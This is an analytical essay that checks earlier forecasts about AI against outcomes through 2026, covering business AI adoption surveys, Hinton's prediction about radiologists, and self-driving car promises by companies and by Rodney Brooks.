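In late 2023, between 3% and 5% of firms in every size group said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early 2025 the overall figure was about 7%, according to *The Emerging AI ’Révolution Tranquille’ in America* (2025), and by September it was close to 10%.

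The first change of wording then nearly doubled the rate, to 17.3% in mid-November 2025. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the Bureau had chosen the original question to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, which the new question included. Among five large industries compared in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the change had the largest proportional effect on manufacturing, where the rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, from roughly 5% to 12%. More than half of the manufacturers using AI were therefore probably using it only in the office.

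### Why the rates differ so much

Near the end of 2025, estimates of the share of American business that used AI ranged from 18% to 78%. Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compared three of the surveys behind these estimates. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), adds a fourth way of counting.

| What the figure counts | What the question covers | Share |
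|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees (Census Bureau) | The same | 32% |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 41% |
| Executives' firms, each counted once (Atlanta Fed) | Any of seven kinds of AI | 69% |
| Executives' firms, weighted by number of employees (Atlanta Fed) | The same | 78% |

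Weighting by employment changes the measured rate of AI use because most firms are small but most employees work for large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and provide 27% of jobs, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. In the spring of 2026, 37% of these large firms used AI. If 18% of all smaller firms did too, about 18% of firms would use AI, but about 29% of employees would work for a firm that used it.

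Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mainly because of differences in who answers and how analysts count them. The working paper's 32% casts some doubt on this, because weighting by employees closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Most of the rest must come from the questions and the people answering them. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, visual content creation and "other", and a list helps people remember what they use. It also did not limit its question to the last two weeks. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel some pressure to report using AI, and that about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents do not know whether their firm uses it.

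Samples of particular kinds of business give higher figures still. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, based on payments data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The figure in the Census survey that month was about 24%. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

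The count of firms is the most literal measure for checking a forecast about ordinary companies, though the weighted count is better for judging how much of the economy AI could affect. The 2017 survey of managers most resembles the Atlanta Fed's survey, so its forecast is also worth comparing with the Atlanta Fed's results.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the managers' five-year forecast period ended. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. It is an example of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request.

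Workers took up generative AI before their employers did. By November 2024, 31% of American workers were using it for their jobs, and a year later 41% were. About 6% of firms reported using any AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the survey of workers, found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and overall faster than either the computer or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product in each case.

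Comparing AI with the personal computer makes AI's adoption look somewhat more impressive than it was. In the 1980s an employer had to buy a computer before an office worker could use one, whereas an employee can open a chatbot in a web browser without asking anybody. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of workers at small American businesses said employees had driven AI adoption mostly on their own, while 11% credited company direction. Much of this use was also light. In November 2025 only 12% of all workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

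At about the same time, adoption by firms seemed to be stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the Census survey that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall among the largest businesses, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Adoption soon picked up, at least on the broader question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives rates of 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 19.8% in April 2026 and 24.6% at the start of October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7%. The dip might have continued on the old question, but nobody can tell because the Bureau stopped asking it just as the argument began.

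The second change of wording followed an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms saying they used AI fell to 24.2% in the next survey, then rose to 25.0% in the fortnight to 1 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first of these surveys. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The dip was therefore more likely due to confusion than to firms giving up AI.

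Firms have been getting better at predicting their own use of AI over short periods. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

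### Did the 2017 forecast fail?

The forecast had not come true by its own date. It required at least 63% of respondents' organisations to be using AI around 2022, when only about 8% of European firms were. Respondents' companies were more advanced than most, with an adoption rate of 23% in 2017, four times the American average. If we crudely assume that they were still four times as likely as other firms to use AI, the European figure for 2023 implies that about 32% of them did, half of what the forecast required.

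The managers' forecast that adoption would go from 23% to 63% in five years implies a logistic curve with a steepness k of about 0.35. European adoption between 2021 and 2023 had a k of about 0.03, and at that rate half of firms would not have been using AI until the next century. Between 2023 and 2025, k was about 0.52. American firms' answers to a question whose wording did not change, from November 2025 to October 2026, give nearly the same figure, 0.50. The managers' idea of how fast AI could spread was therefore not absurd, since adoption has lately been faster than their forecast required, but they were wrong about when the rapid growth would start.

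Each of these estimates is based on two data points. The estimate for 2021 to 2023 is particularly unreliable, since a change of 0.4 percentage points could easily be survey error. If the recent pace held and every firm could eventually adopt AI, half of American firms would be using it by about the end of 2028. The date would be later if some firms could never adopt it.

Whether the forecast has since come true depends on the measure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, much the same kind of people as those surveyed in 2017. It found that 69% of their firms used AI. This is above the forecast level of 63%, which means adoption reached that level no more than about three and a half years late. By the Census Bureau's count of firms, adoption is still well below that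 level.

The managers arguably deserve little credit even for a late success, because they expected a different technology. Ransbotham and colleagues told companies that they would mostly have to build the capability themselves, and warned that off-the-shelf AI programs would probably be limited. BCG's summary, by Gerbert, Reeves and colleagues, said that most business uses required training algorithms on large amounts of the company's own data. One drug company's chief information officer told them that suppliers' products were like "very young children" and not worth the effort of bringing up. Fewer than half of respondents thought their organisation understood what data the algorithms needed.

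ChatGPT removed much of that work, because the supplier had already trained the model and a firm could start with a monthly subscription. The most common uses now involve language. In the European Union, the most common is analysing written text, which 11.8% of firms did in 2025, while in the four-country survey of executives it is generating text. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of that survey, reports that 41% of firms use AI to generate text.

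Companies still use the older kind of machine learning. The same summary puts data processing with machine learning at about 30%, and in Ireland in 2025 data mining was slightly more common than generating language. The 2017 survey defined AI broadly, as computer systems doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, which would include chatbots. By that definition, adoption came late and through a product that few managers probably had in mind. The European figures for 2021 to 2023 suggest that adoption would have taken much longer without chatbots.

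### Effects on productivity and jobs

The managers had forecast large effects from AI as well as its use, but by 2026 those effects were still hard to find. In 2017, about four in five respondents had expected AI to make their organisations more productive. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives what AI had done at their own firms over the previous three years. About nine in ten reported no effect on productivity, and a similar share none on employment. AI raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over the whole three years.

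Light use explains part of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Spending is also very uneven. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that the median firm among its customers spent about $16 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1% typically spent around $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A firm that buys a few subscriptions is unlikely to see a visible change in its output. Economists also describe a productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganisation and training well before productivity rises, so weak early results don't rule out strong gains later.

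The executives' answers are impressions rather than measurements, and few executives could detect a gain of a fraction of a percent. They would probably notice a "large effect" like the one managers forecast in 2017. Most firms had not seen one when the executives answered, about three and a half years after that part of the forecast was due.

On average, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, although 60% expect no effect on productivity at their own firm. The average productivity gain they expect is modest compared with the hopes of 2017. Employees in a parallel American survey expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

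The clearest signs that AI is affecting jobs are among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

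The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), they attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

These results are compatible with what executives report. If a tenth of firms changed their staffing, and most of those did so by hiring fewer beginners, nine in ten executives could truthfully report no effect while graduates found it harder to get a first job. Even at the firms that cut hiring, few managers would count a job they never advertised as one lost to AI.

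The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause. French hiring of young people in exposed occupations began to fall behind in late 2022, and American white-collar employment has been shrinking since April 2023. Yet in late 2023 no more than about 5% of American firms in any size group reported using AI in production. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or their staff may have been using chatbots that the survey missed. But interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, which would reduce employment in many of the same occupations. AI is a more plausible cause of whatever part of the gap has opened since 2025, by which time far more firms were using it.

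## Radiologists and the five-year forecast of 2016

A few months before the managers' survey, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a much narrower forecast. It covered only radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.

### What Hinton said

In autumn 2016, at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience, though he added that "it might be ten years". Both periods have now passed. The podcast Data Skeptic reported both figures in 2017, but many later accounts give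 only the five-year figure.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In 2012 Hinton and his students used it to beat the best existing computer vision methods, as he recounts on the podcast *Machine Learning*. Hospitals already stored scans digitally, and a program can train on more of them than a doctor sees in a career. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that he found the argument compelling too. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton predicted machines would overtake radiologists.

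Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what the software would be able to do, although Hinton named no test to settle it. The advice also depended on hospitals soon being able to buy the software, using it, and then needing fewer doctors.

Others doubted those further steps at the time. In November 2016 the radiologist Keith Dreyer told the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI would augment the profession, not make it obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). Gans and his co-authors later listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the software when they had information it lacked.

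### How well software reads scans

The first results seemed to support Hinton. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But pneumonia is only one of many things a radiologist looks for.

Once the five years were up, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues tested the forecast in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022). They gave a commercial program, Smarturgences, ten mock versions of one part of the exam that British radiologists must pass to qualify. Each mock had 30 X-rays and a pass mark of 90%. Twenty-six radiologists who had passed the real exam within the previous year took the same mocks.

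The program could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. On the rest, it was right 79.5% of the time and passed two of the ten mock exams, while the average radiologist scored 84.8% and passed four. If the uninterpreted images count as wrong, as they would for a human candidate, the program's accuracy falls to 68.7% and it passes none. It found abnormalities about as often as the radiologists did, but raised false alarms on 25% of normal images, compared with 13% for the radiologists. Shelmerdine and colleagues tested only one program, but they chose it because no other product on the market could read both chest and bone X-rays.

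More recent tests have used general AI models, which anyone can open in a web browser. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) consisted of 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 51% for a newer model.

The laboratory's second version, with 200 cases, also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the model with the highest raw accuracy nearly matched the radiologists, but confident mistakes lowered many models' scores.

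| Test | Radiologists | Best AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mock British exams, 2022 | 84.8% | 79.5% (Smarturgences) |
| RadLE, September 2025 | 83% | 30% (GPT-5) |
| RadLE, November 2025 | 83% | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| RadLE 2.0, 2026 | 989 of 2,000 points | 758 points (Claude Fable 5) |

The fall from 79.5% to 30% does not mean AI got worse, because RadLE uses much harder cases and tests models not built for radiology. Developers have released newer models since the 2026 test.

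Specialised models do better on routine work. In its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* of July 2026, the developer Harrison.ai reported that its own model was the only one it tested to reach the pass mark on a simulation of the British exam.

*Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* reports a larger study, in which Mosaic Clinical Technologies ran models on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already interpreted without AI. Panels of radiologists then checked a sample of the findings without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. The models' extra findings raised the number of confirmed findings by about 40% on average. In preliminary figures, the models' draft reports contained serious errors no more often than the original reports did. Both companies were testing their own software, and finding more abnormalities doesn't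 always help patients, since some would never have caused harm.

Software had not overtaken radiologists by 2021, at least on the British test. By 2026 it had arguably overtaken them on many common findings, but the published tests don't show that it had on difficult cases.

### Products and their use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may market medical devices, authorised 18 devices with AI in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. Far fewer than 1,230 programs read scans, because new versions of a product count separately and about a quarter of all entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. As of September 2026, none of the devices used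 generative AI, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. For nearly all the radiology devices, companies only had to show that the device was equivalent to one already on sale. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a review that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 AI devices for outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

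About 48% of radiologists used AI in some form, according to a 2024 estimate that Mousa cites. That figure includes radiologists who used only a single program for spotting strokes. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Radiologists use AI mainly to decide which scans need attention first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, according to Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* (2026). One tool at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). SimonMed (2026), a chain of imaging centres, said that its average time to report a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after it began using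 AI to sort X-rays. This was a before-and-after comparison over three years, so other changes may have contributed.

An older kind of software for mammograms (breast X-rays) shows that wide use does not guarantee a benefit. It did well in trials in the 1990s, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying doctors extra to use it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet at seven clinics that adopted it, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. That software was much cruder than deep learning, and Swedish trials of newer tools for breast screening have had better results.

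### Jobs and pay

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). Mousa reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

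Radiologists' pay and vacancies rose together, which suggests that demand was outgrowing supply, though the number of radiologists might have grown even faster without AI. Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. If the number of training posts had been close to today's, the country would have trained over 5,000 fewer radiologists during a five-year halt.

### Why better software did not remove the job

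Most programs look for one finding in one type of image. A radiologist may have to check a single chest CT for tumours, clots, broken ribs and anything unexpected, so covering a day's work would take dozens of programs. Mousa notes that about 60% of the products deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

A program's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at another hospital, where the equipment and patients differ. Among the 2024 products whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. Developers also tend to train programs on clear images with an agreed diagnosis, but real scans are often messier. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

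Having a doctor check the output does not reliably fix these mistakes. In a 2004 study, specialists using the older mammogram software found barely half of the cancers in a set of images, while a second group found 68% of them without it. Many in the first group seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the image was clear. Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, told Knowable Magazine that it isn't necessarily easy to get radiologists to accept the software's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

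Removing the doctor raises legal and financial problems. The FDA requires the makers of autonomous programs to prove that the software will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, so a hospital that let software sign reports might have to pay for the software's errors. The hospital would also need exceptions to normal billing rules. The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous program that screens for eye disease, agrees to cover damages from the program's errors only if clinics meet strict conditions.

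Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and other work. Mosaic reports that its models made radiologists 27% more efficient on CT scans and 31% on X-rays, which would cut reading time by a little under a quarter. If reading takes 36% of a radiologist's time, that would save only about 8% of the total.

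Faster reading can also increase the number of scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT. Doctors responded to the quicker results by ordering more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

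These obstacles matter more now that some software may be good enough to work alone on certain scans. In 2021, the one product that could read both chest and bone X-rays was still worse than a newly qualified radiologist, so liability rules can't explain much of the forecast's failure.

### Was Hinton just early?

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Judged by the mock exams, even the narrower forecast about image analysis did not come true within five years. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would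 move the date from 2021 to about 2031.

Hinton explained the mistake in more detail in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans, and he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't particularly like people and only interpreted scans. Hinton called himself "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulting on a few tricky cases. He also recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, which is a claim about adoption and stronger than his original claim that software would do better.

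Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could now replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and argues against his view.

The newest models remove some of the obstacles. Mosaic's models examine the whole scan, compare it with the patient's previous one and contribute to a draft report, so a hospital would need far fewer separate programs. Retraining on local data may reduce the drop in accuracy at new hospitals. SimonMed retrained a model on more than 150,000 of its own chest X-ray exams, which raised the share of lung nodules the model detected from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest increase in false alarms.

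Regulators are also starting to adapt. In March 2026 the FDA gave a chest X-ray model from Mosaic's AI laboratory "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not allow the company to sell the model. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that describes a possible way to test them, drawing on how physicians train and qualify.

Even if software read every scan on its own, the number of radiologists might not fall. If reading takes 36% of their time and their other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, a 56% increase in imaging would be about enough to keep all of them busy. Imaging per patient grew by slightly more than that in the eight years after 2000. Radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans, like Hinton's former student, would be at much greater risk of losing work.

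## Self-driving cars and trucks

Hinton was forecasting changes to other people's work, but most forecasts about self-driving vehicles came from companies describing their own plans. The companies often gave a year and sometimes a number, so their forecasts are among the easiest of the period to check. Most concerned "level 4" on the automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. At level 2, a driver has to supervise the whole time. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it works only in a set area and in suitable conditions. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

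### What the companies promised

In August 2016 Ford announced its "intent" to have a high-volume level 4 car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in a commercial ride service in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprinted the press release. On its web page *Looking Further*, Ford no longer called this an intention and stated that it would have such a vehicle in operation by 2021.

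A month later Zimmer, the co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further. He wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. CNNMoney's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016) reported that he expected them to provide all rides within ten.

The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) reported that General Motors had told investors in late 2017 that it would launch fleets of robotaxis (taxis without drivers) in several dense cities in 2019. GM's president said this depended on the company keeping up its "current rate of change". In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The cars would join Waymo's fleet from 2020 and could serve "one million trips per day".

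Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest promise at an event for investors in April 2019. He said there would be over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", and according to Fortune (2019) he expected more than a million Teslas to have the necessary technology by the middle of 2020. At that time, even Waymo's small public service in the Phoenix area still had a person behind the wheel of every car, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*.

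| Company | Threshold | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | High-volume level 4 car with no steering wheel, in a ride service | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| Lyft | Most rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Lyft | All rides in autonomous cars | 2026 | Missed |
| General Motors | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Missed; paid driverless rides began in one city in 2022, and GM closed the business in 2024 |
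| Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 cars, potentially a million trips a day | 2022 | Missed; about 1,500 Jaguars in 2025 and 70,000 trips a day in 2026 |
| Tesla | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; about 2,000 registered in Texas, its main market |

Lyft's forecast was probably the furthest off. Lyft provided nearly 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 19 million a week. Waymo, by far the largest American operator of autonomous cars, now provides a little over 500,000 a week. Even if all of those were Lyft rides, autonomous cars would provide less than 3% of Lyft's rides, five years after Lyft expected them to provide more than half.

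The companies hedged some of these promises. "Up to 20,000" and "a potential one million" are compatible with almost any outcome, so in the table they are interpreted as a customer or investor would have understood them. Musk hedged less. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve the cars everywhere, but he did not acknowledge that the cars might not be ready.

### Slippage under two rules

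How late the promises were depends heavily on what counts as keeping them.

| Promise | Loose rule | Slippage | Strict rule | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, for 2021 | Any company sells rides to the public with nobody at the wheel | −1 year (Waymo, October 2020) | Ford runs its own high-volume car with no steering wheel | At least 5 years |
| Tesla, for 2020 | Tesla carries passengers with no supervisor in the car | 6 years (January 2026) | Tesla has a million robotaxis on the road | At least 6 years |

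If another company's car counts and it can have a steering wheel and be built in small numbers, the technology Ford described arrived in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, a year early. But Ford had forecast a car with no steering wheel, built in high volume, which would have made it cheap and common. If another company's car counts but must have no steering wheel, the date moves to August 2026, when Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas. That is five years after Ford's 2021 target, a delay as long as the original forecast period. Tesla followed in September with its two-seat Cybercab.

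The choice of rule barely changes Tesla's delay so far, but the delay under the strict rule will keep growing. Tesla has about 2,000 cars registered in Texas, 0.2% of the promised million, and would have to double that number nine times to keep the promise. A six-year delay is also far worse for Tesla, which was forecasting less than two years ahead, than it would be for Ford, whose forecast looked further ahead.

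### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), which covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to score the predictions every year until 2050. He explained that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration, and he returned to this theme in a 2026 essay on four time scales. Many readers thought he was far too pessimistic.

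Brooks (2020) restates the format of his predictions. "NET 2028" means that an event will happen no earlier than 2028, so the prediction is wrong only if the event happens before then. "BY 2031" means that the event will have happened by then. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

| Event | Brooks's date | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
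| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Has not happened |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Over 10 cities, but the cars have no other use |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | 15 cities |
| City bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Has not happened |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | NET 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco from 2024, though Brooks disputes it |

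In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" and were if anything a little too optimistic. He compares them with twenty forecasts by car and technology executives that he collected in 2017. Eighteen of those had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 review, Brooks scored seven more predictions early because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt. These included the one about 50 cities and one that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. The review left him with 19 unscored predictions, none dated before 2030.

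This is a much better record than the executives', but the format helped. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is correct as long as the event doesn't happen before the date, so giving every event a NET date of 2050 would also have produced a perfect score so far. Of the 18 entries in Brooks's table on cars, 15 have a NET date and three are marked "not in my lifetime" (NIML). Only the entry on banning human drivers also has a "by" date, so it is the only one that slow progress could prove wrong, and Brooks now describes it as "in grave danger". The NET dates were still informative in 2018, because many executives were publicly committed to earlier ones. Brooks was right to expect delay, but the NET dates are not evidence that he knew how long it would be.

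When he predicted that something would happen by a specific date, he was sometimes too optimistic. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused their flights.

The forecast most likely to have been too pessimistic is Brooks's date for a taxi service that can pick up and drop off anywhere. He wrote at the start of 2025 that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years before that date. He does not count this as a miss. He puts it in a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies delivered something that resembles the promise but isn't what everyone expected. He points out that Waymo's cars still rely on people. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers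 shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo also still chooses where its cars stop, and it rarely drops him right at his house.

His objection has some merit, because the economic case for robotaxis was that they would need no staff. But Brooks doesn't apply it consistently. When he scored his prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote helpers, because the prediction was safe even with them included. If those services count, his 2032 prediction has already failed. The use of remote help was also public knowledge when he made his predictions. At a trade show in January 2017, Nissan had shown a control room for guiding stuck cars. And SAE's definition of level 4 allows remote staff to advise a car, as long as they don't drive it.

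Brooks also seems to have underestimated how quickly driverless taxi services would expand in 2026. In January he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and in July that all its driverless taxis had a person inside or in a car following them. By November Tesla was running cars without supervisors in eight metropolitan areas. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities during the year, but by 2 September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Going from 15 cities to 50 in 2027 still looks very unlikely, so his prediction should hold.

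### Deployment at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provided 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Most of that growth came before 2026. In February 2026, Waymo was already providing over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It has since more than doubled its number of markets, but its weekly rides have grown by perhaps a quarter.

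California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is around 70% of the national total, so Waymo's service in most of its newer cities must still be small. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Tesla is growing faster from a smaller base. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It passed Waymo's total in the state in November. Registration only means that a car may operate. Tesla's cars had driven just 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October. Privately owned Teslas remain at level 2.

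Waymo's roughly 4,000 self-driving vehicles and Tesla's 2,000 make up about one in every 50,000 vehicles on American roads. The executives whom the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2015 expected one in ten to be self-driving by about now. The business also loses money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

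China has a robotaxi industry of similar size. Baidu, the search company, began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Its Apollo Go service peaked at more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, compared with Waymo's average of about 290,000 a week that year. Baidu's rival Pony.ai had more than a thousand robotaxis by the end of 2025.

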